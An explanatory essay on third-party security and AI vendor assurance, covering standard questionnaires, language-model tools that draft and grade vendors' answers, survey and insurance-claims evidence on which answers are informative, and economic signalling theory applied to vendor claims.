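# Third-party AI assurance when vendors and buyers both automate it

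## What is third-party assurance, and which parts of it do language models now do?

Third-party assurance is evidence about a vendor's security or AI risk that a buyer uses to decide whether to deal with that vendor. It may come from the vendor, an auditor or a rating company. Most of it concerns controls, which are safeguards such as multi-factor login or a review before the vendor updates a model. Buyers want this evidence because a vendor that stores their data or runs inside their systems can expose them to a breach, and they cannot see from outside how carefully the vendor works. Collecting and judging the evidence is called third-party risk management.

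The main instrument is the questionnaire, a list of questions the vendor answers about its own controls. Lee (2025), in *Why Security Questionnaires Are a Familiar—but Ineffective—Norm for Assessing Risk*, traces questionnaires to the late 1990s and their wider adoption to 2005, when the membership organisation Shared Assessments developed a standard one. Audit reports, certificates and security ratings have developed alongside questionnaires. Vendors now use language models to draft answers, and buyers and certifiers use them to read and grade those answers.

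Suppose a bank wants to buy a customer-service assistant from a software company. The assistant runs on a language model and will read account records.

### The buyer sends a questionnaire

The bank first decides whether this vendor needs an assessment. The best recent figures on how buyers do this come from ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,465 practitioners in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, ran the survey for ProcessUnity, which sells assessment software and so benefits from a finding that manual assessment is slow and patchy. Only about 3% of the 45,675 people in the sampling frame gave usable replies, and many of the figures are respondents' estimates about their own companies, so the figures are useful only as rough magnitudes.

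About two-thirds of respondents assess a vendor when it is critical to the business, when it has access to their most confidential information, or when it could affect their regulatory compliance. The bank's assistant would probably meet all three criteria. On average, companies assess 36% of the third parties they deal with.

Next the bank chooses its questions. A quarter of respondents wrote their own questionnaire, about a quarter use an industry standard, and most of the rest combine the two or work from regulatory requirements. The Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), the 2005 standard, now covers 21 risk domains, from access control to artificial intelligence. Shared Assessments' *SIG EV Questionnaire* lists a corporate licence at $7,000 a year. According to the risk-management company Rescana, the Core version has several hundred questions and is meant for vendors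 that handle sensitive data, while the Lite version is a much shorter first screen.

The other common standard is the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance. It covers cloud services and takes answers of yes, no or not applicable, with space for a justification. Since 2025 the Alliance has also published a version for AI services, the AI-CAIQ. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) puts the current edition at 320 questions. They correspond to the 247 controls in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which are grouped into 18 domains, including one on model security.

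The sample question in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" Other questions rest on more technical controls, whose text appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). Turned into plain questions, two of them would run roughly as follows:

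- Do you compare checksums of your saved model files at least once a year? (A checksum is a short fingerprint of a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.)
- Do you have a process for assessing how an attacker could manipulate each of your models?

Buyers add their own questions. The American Civil Liberties Union uses a nine-page *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025), on which the vendor marks yes, no or not applicable, describes the control in a comment and indicates what evidence exists. GovRAMP, an American organisation that works on cloud security for state and local government, suggests that public buyers ask whether the vendor built the model or got it from another company, and where the buyer's data will go. Such questions are still unusual. Only 18% of respondents to ProcessUnity's survey include AI among the risks they assess, compared with 58% for cybersecurity.

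### The vendor answers and attaches reports

Lee estimates that a software company spends 5 to 15 hours answering each questionnaire and says that larger companies may receive hundreds a month. (The compliance company Vanta, which sells an alternative to questionnaires, first published Lee's essay.) This workload created the market for tools that answer questionnaires.

A typical answering tool keeps a store of the vendor's policies, audit reports and earlier answers. For each new question, it searches the store for relevant passages, and a language model drafts a reply from them. An employee then edits or approves the draft. According to Conveyor, which sells such a tool, an analyst at the customer-service software company Zendesk uploads the questionnaire, the model generates answers from Zendesk's knowledge base, and staff review all of them. When a customer requires replies through its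 own web portal, a browser extension reads the questions and fills in the replies. Wolfia sells a similar product that cites the vendor's documents in each answer.

Conveyor's sales material says that 80% of the answers its tool drafts at Zendesk need no edits. This measures how often reviewers left a draft unchanged, not how often the draft was true. A tool that works from documents can be no more accurate than the documents. If asked about checksums, it would answer yes because the security policy requires a yearly comparison, without finding out whether anyone had made the comparison.

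An answer like that is a self-attestation, a vendor's statement about itself that nobody else has checked. To support it, the software company attaches reports from outsiders. The most familiar in the United States is the SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls under criteria set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Compliance software now helps prepare such reports too, and the accusations against the start-up Delve concern that kind of automation.

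ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for management systems, the first for information security and the second for AI. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews that a company uses to run part of its business. The International Organization for Standardization writes the standards, but separate certification bodies audit vendors and issue the certificates. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year in between.

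An ISO 42001 certificate is therefore broader but less specific evidence than a yes in the AI-CAIQ. Bregkou compares the standard with the Alliance's matrix control by control and finds that it fully covers 145 of the 247 controls, partly covers 97 and omits 5. The Alliance has an interest in showing that its own catalogue adds something, but the two do differ in kind, because an auditor can find a working system for managing AI risk without reporting a result for every safeguard in it. Other certificates have deliberate gaps. AIUC-1, a newer certification for AI agents, leaves physical security, staffing and other general matters to ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which is one reason a vendor may attach several documents at once.

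The Cloud Security Alliance combines these pieces in a public registry. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the two levels of its programme for AI services. At Level 1, a vendor publishes its own completed AI-CAIQ. It can also submit the answers to Valid-AI-ted, the Alliance's AI scorer, and earn a badge if they pass. Level 2 adds an outside audit through ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or both, or through SOC 2. It also requires a pass from Valid-AI-ted, according to the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*.

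When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched Level 2 in November 2025, Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* shows an ISO 42001 certificate from October 2025 and an AI-CAIQ that passed the AI scorer in November. Zendesk's staff also use Conveyor to answer customers, so automated answering and automated grading are both already routine at one large vendor. This does not establish that one model wrote the answers another model graded, because Conveyor describes customers' questionnaires and not the registry submission.

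The bank can also get evidence without asking the vendor. Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard scan for problems visible from the internet, such as unpatched servers and badly configured websites, and turn the results into an outside-in security rating. In ProcessUnity's survey, 45% of respondents use independent ratings like these alongside questionnaires. The scans reveal little of what the AI-CAIQ covers, because model files and internal reviews are not public.

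| Instrument | Who produces it | Who pays | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | Shared Assessments writes the questions, the vendor the answers | Usually the buyer, for the licence; the vendor, in staff time | The buyer, if anybody |
| CAIQ and AI-CAIQ | The Cloud Security Alliance writes the questions, the vendor the answers | The vendor, in staff time | The buyer; the Alliance's AI scorer if the vendor submits to it |
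| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The vendor | The accounting firm, whose own work is open to peer review |
| ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 certificate | A certification body | The vendor | The certification body, usually under an accreditation body's oversight |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | The vendor and an outside auditor | The vendor | The auditor and the Alliance's AI scorer |
| Outside-in rating | A rating company | Mostly buyers, by subscription; some rated vendors too | The rating company; the vendor can dispute errors |

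Wherever an outside auditor signs, the vendor pays.

### The buyer scores, follows up and decides

The bank may wait months for its answers. In ProcessUnity's survey, 60% of respondents said that vendors typically take four months or longer to return a questionnaire, and respondents estimated that 27% of vendors never return one. Of the responses that arrive, 43% need further attention. A single assessment takes more than 40 hours of staff time at 63% of the companies surveyed.

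To turn answers into a grade, the bank needs a scorer, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model. It also needs criteria for a good answer, which the standard questionnaires do not supply. ServiceNow's *Using the SIG questionnaire for a risk assessment*, a guide for users of its risk software, warns that the SIG templates come without correct answers, so each buyer has to define them. Two banks can therefore grade the same vendor's replies differently.

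According to Wolters Kluwer's *Where AI delivers value in third-party risk management* (2026), buyers' tools at this stage pick out incomplete replies and inconsistencies, compare the answers with last year's and with the buyer's own requirements, and summarise long attachments such as penetration-test reports, which describe attacks a vendor has commissioned on its own systems. People still judge whether the evidence is sufficient, according to the report. Wolters Kluwer sells this kind of software, and it stresses human judgement partly to reassure customers. Sorting answers is also closer to grading them than this description suggests, because an analyst who reads only the ten answers that a tool has flagged, out of 320, has accepted the tool's assessment of the other 310.

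Reviewers then ask follow-up questions. Wolfia lists some about AI, including whether the vendor can share a completed risk assessment for a feature the buyer would use, and whether an assessment has ever led the vendor to reject or change a feature. These are better than most questions in a standard form because they concern particular events, so a vendor can't answer them with a general policy. But Wolfia publishes the list for vendors, who can prepare for it.

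After a poor score, the bank is more likely to ask the vendor to fix the problems than to reject it, and to sign before the repairs are finished. Only 16% of ProcessUnity's respondents said that 90% or more of such repairs are complete before they take a vendor on, and 18% said that none are. Asked why half or more were left undone, 46% cited an immediate need for the vendor. Repairs take 5.8 months on average, according to the survey's data table. The Ponemon Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, a summary of the same research, says six days, but this must be an error, since more than half of respondents said repairs take four months or longer.

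After the purchase, the bank should reassess the vendor from time to time. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents receive updates on a vendor's condition once a year, and 18% never receive them.

On the buyer's side, 44% of respondents already use AI in third-party risk management (19% fully and 25% in part), and another 23% expect to adopt it within twelve months. Use is 48% among large companies and 40% among smaller ones. The survey asked about "AI tools" in general, so the 44% includes software that does much less than grade answers. The survey did not cover vendors' own use of AI or estimate how many of the answers buyers receive began as a model's draft.

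### When an answer is informative

When ProcessUnity asked respondents to pick the three main benefits of AI in this work, realised or expected, 53% chose freeing staff for more valuable tasks and only 34% chose a lower likelihood of a breach. A process can become cheaper and faster while the buyer learns no more from it than before, or even less.

To keep these apart, imagine two types of vendor. Sound vendors have the controls that a buyer asks about, and weak vendors lack them. An answer is informative if sound vendors give it more often than weak ones, so that seeing it should change the buyer's estimate of which type it is dealing with. The likelihood ratio expresses how informative the answer is:

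likelihood ratio = share of sound vendors that give the answer ÷ share of weak vendors that give it

In an invented example using the question about checksums, 50 of 100 vendors are sound and 50 are weak. Ninety per cent of the sound vendors answer yes (a few misread the question), and so do 30% of the weak ones. The likelihood ratio of a yes is therefore 90 ÷ 30, or 3. The bank receives 60 yeses, 45 from sound vendors and 15 from weak ones, so a yes raises the chance that a vendor is sound from 50% to 75%. The 40 noes come from 5 sound vendors and 35 weak ones, so a no lowers the chance to 12.5%.

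In general, the odds that a vendor is sound, given its answer, equal the odds before the answer multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. If weak vendors also said yes 90% of the time, the ratio would be 1, the odds would not change, and the bank would have no reason to ask the question.

If the answers to several questions are independent among vendors of the same type, their ratios multiply. Two yeses with a ratio of 3 each would then give a combined ratio of 9, which turns even odds into a 90% chance that the vendor is sound. Answers to real questionnaires aren't independent in this way. When one tool drafts 320 answers from one set of policies, the answers tend to be good or bad together, so the last hundred add much less information than the first few.

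The same measure applies to the final score. If 80% of sound vendors pass the bank's assessment and 20% of weak ones do, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. In ProcessUnity's survey, 86% of respondents reported at least one breach or security incident through a third party in the past year (the headline figure of 90% includes 4% who were unsure), but the survey does not compare vendors that scored well with vendors that scored badly, so it cannot be used to calculate the real ratio. Buyers rarely have a better idea of it. Only about half measure the effectiveness of their assessments, and the metric they name most often is an increase in the number completed.

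The main question about automation is whether the final score still separates sound vendors from weak ones when language models both write and grade the answers. Faster tools could let a bank assess far more than 36% of its vendors, which would tell it more about its suppliers as a whole if the likelihood ratio of a pass stayed at 4. If the ratio fell to 1, the bank would have no more reason to trust vendors that passed than those that failed, even if it assessed all of them.

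## How much did vendors' answers tell buyers before language models?

Before language models, buyers learned very little when a vendor said it met all their requirements, because most vendors said so. Some narrower answers were more informative. Companies that reported certain demanding controls had fewer cyber insurance claims than companies that did not, although they were answering an insurance broker rather than a customer.

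### Buyers' trust in the answers

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* reports a survey of 154 practitioners, about two-thirds of them in financial services. At 81% of their companies, at least three-quarters of vendors claimed perfect compliance on the questionnaire. Only 14% of the practitioners were highly confident that vendors met the requirements, and 34% said they believed vendors' answers. Practitioners were no more likely to believe answers to long questionnaires than to short ones.

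The 81% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Its chart is headed "Do you require vendor remediation?", and according to the summary, 81% of companies rarely require vendors to fix anything. A buyer might require no fixes because the vendor reported no gaps, or because nobody followed up on the gaps it did report.

A successor survey, the Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management*, had 112 respondents. Only 4% of them, four or five people, were highly confident that vendors' answers matched their actual security. The 2020 figure was 14%, or about 22 people, but that figure concerned whether vendors met the requirements, not whether their answers were accurate. With so few people and different questions, the drop is weak evidence that trust fell. The 2020 survey is also the better baseline because it predates ChatGPT.

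Both surveys measured practitioners' trust in vendors' answers. Nobody checked the answers against the vendors' systems, so the practitioners may have been too suspicious or not suspicious enough. RiskRecon also benefits from distrust of questionnaires, because it sells security ratings as an alternative. It recruited many of the 2020 respondents at workshops where its own experts spoke.

### Why a claim of full compliance told buyers so little

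Even if the practitioners' suspicions were wrong, a claim that nearly every vendor makes cannot help a buyer much. Suppose that 70 of 100 vendors are sound. Ninety-five per cent of the sound vendors claim full compliance, and so do 80% of the weak ones. (These figures are invented.) The buyer receives 66.5 claims from sound vendors and 24 from weak ones, on average, so the chance that a vendor making the claim is sound is:

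66.5 ÷ (66.5 + 24) = 73%

The claim has moved the buyer from 70% to about 73%. Its likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2.

An admission of a gap is much more informative. Only about 9.5 vendors in 100 admit one, 3.5 of them sound and 6 weak, so an admission lowers the chance that the vendor is sound to 37%. A questionnaire like this therefore catches a few weak vendors but gives the buyer almost no new reason to trust those that admit no gaps.

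An answer that a share *c* of all vendors give can raise the buyer's estimate that a vendor is sound by a factor of at most 1 ÷ *c*, and it reaches that limit only if every sound vendor gives it. If three-quarters of vendors claim full compliance, the claim can raise the estimate from 60% to at most 80%, or to at most 67% if nine-tenths of vendors make it.

### Which answers went with fewer insurance claims

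Judging how informative real answers are requires a record of what happened to the companies that gave them, and insurance brokers have such records. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) matched companies' answers to the broker's cyber self-assessment, which has hundreds of questions, with their claims and incident notices. The claims and notices covered November 2020 to November 2021, ending a year before ChatGPT appeared.

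The analysts converted the answers to yes or no and calculated a "signal strength" for each question:

signal strength = share of companies answering no that had an incident ÷ share of companies answering yes that had one

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often. The strongest result, 5.58, was for hardening, which means replacing weak default settings with secure ones. Companies were asked whether their software enforces those settings and reapplies them across their systems.

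How much a buyer learns from a yes depends on both signal strength and the share of companies that say yes. Marsh McLennan published those shares and an overall incident rate of 9.6%, which allow a rough calculation. For hardening, 96% said yes. If *r* is the incident rate among them, then 0.96*r* + 0.04 × 5.58*r* = 9.6%, so *r* is 8.1%. The last two columns below come from the same calculation, which assumes that the overall rate applies to the companies that answered each question.

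| Control the company reports | Share answering yes | Signal strength | Incident rate after a yes | Incident rate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software enforces secure settings | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45% |
| Software manages administrator rights on each computer | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 18% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11% |
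| Simulated phishing attacks on staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 16% |

When a company answers yes to the question about hardening, its expected incident rate drops only from 9.6% to 8.1%. Answering no raises the rate to 45%, but only 4% of companies did so, and Marsh McLennan gives neither the number of companies nor a margin of error. Only about a third of companies could answer yes to the question about administrator rights, and that answer cuts the expected rate by more than half.

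The same figures give approximate likelihood ratios if we treat companies that had no incident as sound and companies that had one as weak. A yes on hardening has a ratio of about 1.2, close to that of the invented claim of full compliance, and a yes on administrator rights has a ratio of about 2.4. Both ratios probably understate how well the answers separate sound companies from weak ones, because many weak companies go a year without an incident and some sound ones have one.

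A company's yes to a question about a security control can tell a buyer almost nothing even when the control works, as multi-factor login shows. Of three questions about it, one had a signal strength of 1.25 and the others 0.85 and 0.84, so companies that said yes to either of those two had slightly more incidents than companies that said no. Only companies that said yes to all three had a modest advantage, at 1.44. Yet *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, cites research on Microsoft accounts in which multi-factor login reduced the risk of compromise by 99%. The review suggests that companies lose some of the protection when they introduce the control unevenly. Marsh McLennan's clients may also face more capable attackers.

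### How far the insurance evidence applies to vendors

Marsh McLennan's figures are correlations. Its analysts tested each control separately, without adjusting for a company's other controls. The review criticises this because some other difference between the companies could explain the results. For example, a careful company might harden its systems and also avoid incidents for unrelated reasons. This problem matters much more to a company deciding which control to install than to a buyer, who can treat a yes as a sign of a careful vendor even if the control itself does nothing.

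The sample is a bigger problem for buyers because it may be missing the weakest companies. It consists of companies that deal with a broker, and insurers had begun to refuse cover to applicants without the main controls. Marsh McLennan also sells insurance services and security advice, and outsiders cannot check its data. It does not make clear whether the companies answered before the period for which it counted their claims.

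Insurance applicants also have different incentives from vendors. Eight of the nine British underwriters interviewed for *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) used application forms that companies fill in themselves. Discounts for security controls can reach 25% of the premium, which tempts applicants to exaggerate, but an insurer can investigate after an incident and refuse to pay if the answers were false. A vendor that exaggerates may win a contract, and it faces a comparable risk only if the contract or the law creates one. The same question could therefore be much more informative on an insurance form than in a sales process.

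*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, an independent test by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used answers from a compulsory government survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. It analysed the 993 firms that knew about security guidance the national cyber directorate had issued in 2017. Each firm had answered yes or no for 20 controls and said whether it had handled a cyber attack in the previous twelve months.

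Firms that said they had all six of the most basic controls, such as a strong password policy and up-to-date software, were about 10 percentage points more likely to report an attack than otherwise similar firms. Gandal and colleagues explain that firms often add controls after an attack, and that attractive targets protect themselves more. The survey also counted failed attempts, so firms with better monitoring may have noticed more of them.

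To correct for timing, the researchers used full implementation of the 2017 guidance as a sign that a firm had probably adopted its controls before the attacks. The relationship then reversed. For large, high-revenue firms that used cloud services and sold online, having all six controls lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 80% to 42%. The estimate is imprecise (two-sided p = 0.09) and assumes that implementing the guidance affected attacks only through the controls.

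Controls can therefore work even when a plain yes is associated with more attacks. A buyer who sees only the yes is in the same position as the researchers before their correction. Further questions can help. Among firms reporting all six controls, 47% of those that had fully implemented the guidance reported an attack, compared with 65% of those that had not.

The firms also seem to have been fairly candid with the government. Only 37% reported all six basic controls and only 39% said they had fully implemented the guidance, which Gandal and colleagues take as a sign of honest answers. By contrast, at most companies in the 2020 RiskRecon survey, at least three-quarters of vendors claimed to meet every requirement. The firms and the questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but one would expect this gap if the prospect of a sale encourages vendors to say yes.

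### Which kinds of question carried information

When Marsh McLennan repeated its analysis in 2025, more companies had the standard controls. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), the share of companies with software that detects and responds to attacks on individual computers rose from 82% to 91% between the two reports, and multi-factor login became almost universal. Some of the increase may reflect companies getting better at filling in the forms, since insurers now expect these controls. Either way, a yes answer distinguishes companies less than it used to.

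Buyers could still learn about a vendor's breach risk by asking about the extent and quality of its controls. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) links each additional 25 percentage points of computers covered by detection software to a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, a company with full coverage is about 27% less likely to have a breach than one with a quarter of its computers covered, although both can truthfully say that they use the software. Using login methods that resist phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood than using other multi-factor methods. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that realistic, up-to-date staff training was a better sign than frequent training.

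Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. That is a signal strength of only about 1.15, so a vendor's answer about rehearsals is a weak signal by itself. The result is curious because a response plan mainly limits damage after an attack has succeeded. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that planning encourages better security elsewhere in the company. Well-run companies may also be more likely to hold rehearsals. Under either explanation, a buyer gains the same small amount of information.

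The review of 18 studies draws on a wider range of evidence and reaches a similar conclusion, that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Patching speed was among the most consistent predictors of incidents, including in studies that measured it by scanning companies from outside. Marsh McLennan asked about a patching target, which a company can set without meeting it.

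A buyer could learn more about the same 100 vendors, of which 70 are sound, by asking a more specific question. For example, the buyer could ask what share of a vendor's laptops run detection software that blocks attacks, and request this month's coverage report. If 80% of sound vendors and 20% of weak ones give a good answer, the good answers come from 56 sound vendors and 6 weak ones. A good answer therefore raises the chance that a vendor is sound from 70% to 90%.

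A poor answer lowers the chance that a vendor is sound to 37%, as an admitted gap did earlier. But the buyer now receives 38 poor answers, compared with nine or ten admitted gaps before, and 24 of them come from weak vendors, compared with 6 before. The drawback of the specific question is that 14 sound vendors also give a poor answer, and the buyer must follow up with them or lose them.

Before language models, the informative answers were mostly admissions that a common control was missing, and good answers about demanding controls or how fully a company used them. A yes to a general question about a common control added little. This evidence comes almost entirely from conventional security, and none of the twelve areas that Marsh McLennan tracks concerns AI risk. *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice* (Adriko and Nurse, 2024) found that insurers' forms also underrepresent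 governance controls, the policies and reviews that make up much of an AI questionnaire. Buyers have no comparable insurance claims data for interpreting a yes to the AI-CAIQ question "Are audit policies reviewed annually?"

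## Why would a vendor's claim about itself be believed at all?

A weak vendor has at least as much to gain from claiming to be sound as a sound one does, so a buyer needs a reason to believe the claim. Economists worked out the main reasons between 1970 and 1982, in papers about used cars, job applicants and boxes of apples. A buyer can believe a claim if it would cost a weak vendor too much to imitate, if the buyer can check it, or if the vendor would be penalized for making it falsely. Any other claim is cheap talk, which helps a buyer only when the vendor wants much the same outcome as the buyer.

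### What happens when buyers cannot tell vendors apart

Suppose half the vendors in a market are sound and half are weak. In this invented example, a sound vendor's service is worth $100,000 to a buyer and costs the vendor $70,000 to provide. A weak vendor's service is worth $20,000, because of the breaches it is likely to cause, and costs $10,000 to provide. Either sale could leave both buyer and vendor better off, with a combined gain of $30,000 if the vendor is sound and $10,000 if it is weak.

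If buyers cannot tell sound vendors from weak ones, they will pay at most the average value, $60,000. Sound vendors would lose $10,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave. Buyers then learn that only weak vendors remain and cut their offer to $20,000. With 100 vendors and one sale each, the gains from trade fall from a possible $2 million to $500,000.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made this argument about used cars. An owner knows whether a car is a lemon and a buyer does not, so a good car fetches no more than a bad one, and owners of good cars keep them. With many grades of quality, the market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer. At a price *p* of up to 2, only owners of cars of quality *p* or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which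 is worth only 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer. At prices above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is still worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price, although every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner.

Real buyers know more than this, and sound vendors have not all left the software market, but the example still shows how much a buyer needs to know. Sound vendors stay if the price is at least $70,000, so the buyer must put the chance of dealing with one at 62.5% or more. Starting from even odds, that takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. The invented claim of full compliance, with its ratio of 1.2, would raise the price only to about $63,500. A yes with a ratio of 3, as in the checksum example, would raise it to $80,000 and keep sound vendors in the market, provided weak vendors kept answering as before, but that price gives every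 weak vendor a strong reason to start saying yes.

Hidden quality also discourages vendors from improving. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge sellers by an average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the whole group. A sound vendor might therefore stay in the market but stop paying for controls that no buyer can see.

### Proof that a weak vendor cannot afford

Now suppose vendors can supply a proof, such as a demanding outside test, that costs a sound vendor $20,000 and a weak one $90,000. The weak vendor pays more because it must first build the controls or find a way to fake them. If buyers believe the proof, they pay $100,000 to vendors that have it and $20,000 to those that don't. The $80,000 difference is less than the proof would cost a weak vendor, so it doesn't try. A sound vendor earns $10,000 after paying for the proof and the service, which is better than leaving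 the market. Only sound vendors therefore supply the proof, so the buyers' beliefs are correct.

| Cost of proof to a sound vendor | Cost of proof to a weak vendor | Weak vendor's profit with the proof, if buyers believe it | Weak vendor's profit without it | Who supplies the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $90,000 | $0 | $10,000 | Sound vendors only |
| $15,000 | $85,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Sound vendors only |
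| $15,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 | $10,000 | Both types would, so buyers stop paying extra for it |

If both costs fall by $5,000, the proof still distinguishes sound vendors from weak ones, and sound vendors are better off because they spend less on it. If instead the weak vendor's cost falls to $15,000, both types get the proof, so a vendor that has it is again worth only the average of $60,000. A sound vendor would lose $25,000 at that price, so it leaves, and the market fails as it did without any proof. A signal can become much cheaper and still be informative, as long as a weak vendor would spend more on imitating it than the vendor would gain.

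Between these cases, the signal at first weakens gradually. Suppose the proof costs a sound vendor $15,000 and a weak one $75,000. A few weak vendors now buy it, which lowers what buyers will pay for a vendor with the proof. Once about one weak vendor in 15 has it, that price has fallen to $95,000 and the remaining weak vendors gain nothing by buying it. But if the proof costs weak vendors less than $65,000, enough of them buy it that the price no longer covers sound vendors' costs, and sound vendors leave. Just before that point, sound vendors are still more than four times as likely as weak ones to have the proof, so this market can collapse while its main signal is fairly informative.

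In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) developed this theory for employers who cannot observe how productive an applicant will be. In the paper's main example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. A level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least some level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers get no education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and more productive workers get *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any *y*\* between 1 and 2.

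In this example, education doesn't make workers more productive. It separates the two groups only because it takes one group more effort than the other. A requirement of 1.9 takes more effort to meet than one of 1.1 but sorts them no better. Similarly, a security certificate could sort vendors without making any of them more secure, and a stricter version could cost more without sorting them better.

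A signal must cost weak vendors more than sound ones to work, but Spence shows that this difference is not enough. In the vendor market, a sound vendor will not pay more than $30,000 for a proof, even if the same proof would cost a weak vendor $200,000. This is a particular problem for small vendors, which must spread the cost of an audit over few customers.

Spence also found that a requirement can persist when everybody meets it and nobody learns anything from it. Suppose that 70 of 100 vendors are sound, so the average vendor is worth $76,000, and that buyers treat any vendor without a completed questionnaire as weak. Sound vendors will complete the questionnaire if it costs them less than $6,000. Weak vendors will too, because refusing would cut their price to $20,000. Buyers then learn nothing from a completed questionnaire, but any vendor that stopped completing it would be treated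 as weak.

A vendor cannot change some facts about itself. Spence calls such attributes indices, as distinct from signals, which a person can choose to acquire. A vendor's age is an index, and so is its history of breaches, since the vendor cannot undo a breach. A buyer still has to find out about the breaches, and a clean history may only mean that the vendor was lucky or failed to notice an attack.

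### When cheap talk is worth hearing

People often act sensibly on claims that cost nothing to make and that they cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explained when this can work. In their model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. The sender reports only a range within which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

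Suppose a vendor's ability to protect data is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the buyer wants to give it data of matching sensitivity. The vendor would like data 10 points more sensitive than it can handle, because that work pays better, but no more, because a breach would hurt it too. The buyer cannot trust an exact figure, since a vendor at 50 would claim 60.

The vendor can still credibly say whether it belongs to a low group, from 0 to 30, or a high group, from 30 to 100. The buyer gives each group data to match its average ability, which is 15 for the low group and 65 for the high one. A vendor at exactly 30 wants data at level 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference. Vendors below 30 prefer the low group's data and vendors above 30 prefer the high group's, so all of them tell the truth. If vendors instead wanted data 25 points beyond their ability, the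 dividing line would fall to zero and their messages would carry no information.

*Sorting through Cheap Talk* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2024) reports a 2013 field experiment in which cheap talk worked. A large online labour market asked 50,877 employers what kind of worker they wanted: entry-level at the lowest rates, a mix of experience and value, or expert at higher rates. The platform showed job-seekers the choices of some employers but not others.

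Some employers knew in advance whether job-seekers would see their choice, and they chose much the same either way (p = 0.17). Other employers did not know, so the researchers could measure the effect of showing the choice. When job-seekers could see that an employer wanted experts, its applicants had previously earned 7.4% more on the platform than applicants to similar employers whose choice was hidden. When they could see that an employer wanted entry-level workers, its applicants' past earnings were 18.4% lower. Horton and colleagues estimate that showing the choices raised total spending on the platform by about 3%.

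Employers had a reason to be honest. Workers asked for higher wages from employers who said they wanted experts, so an employer with a simple task would have paid for skill it didn't need if it had said the same. In the researchers' model, honesty generally breaks down when employers' preferences are too similar.

In this experiment, buyers made claims about what they wanted, whereas in a security questionnaire, sellers make claims about how good they are. The closest equivalents in a questionnaire are questions about fit, such as what size of customer the product suits or whether it works with the buyer's login system. A vendor that answers these falsely may win a customer it will struggle to serve. But every vendor wants the buyer to believe its security controls are effective, so the buyer learns nothing from a bare yes to that question.

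### When a buyer can check, silence counts against the vendor

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box. It cannot lie about the number, because the buyer can count the apples later, but it may say as little as it likes. If the seller says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, the seller reveals the true number, even if it has no competitors.

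Suppose a group of vendors has taken an outside security test, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they all kept quiet, buyers would assume a score of 50, so vendors with higher scores would publish them. The silent vendors would then average 25, so those above 25 would have a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst were silent. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

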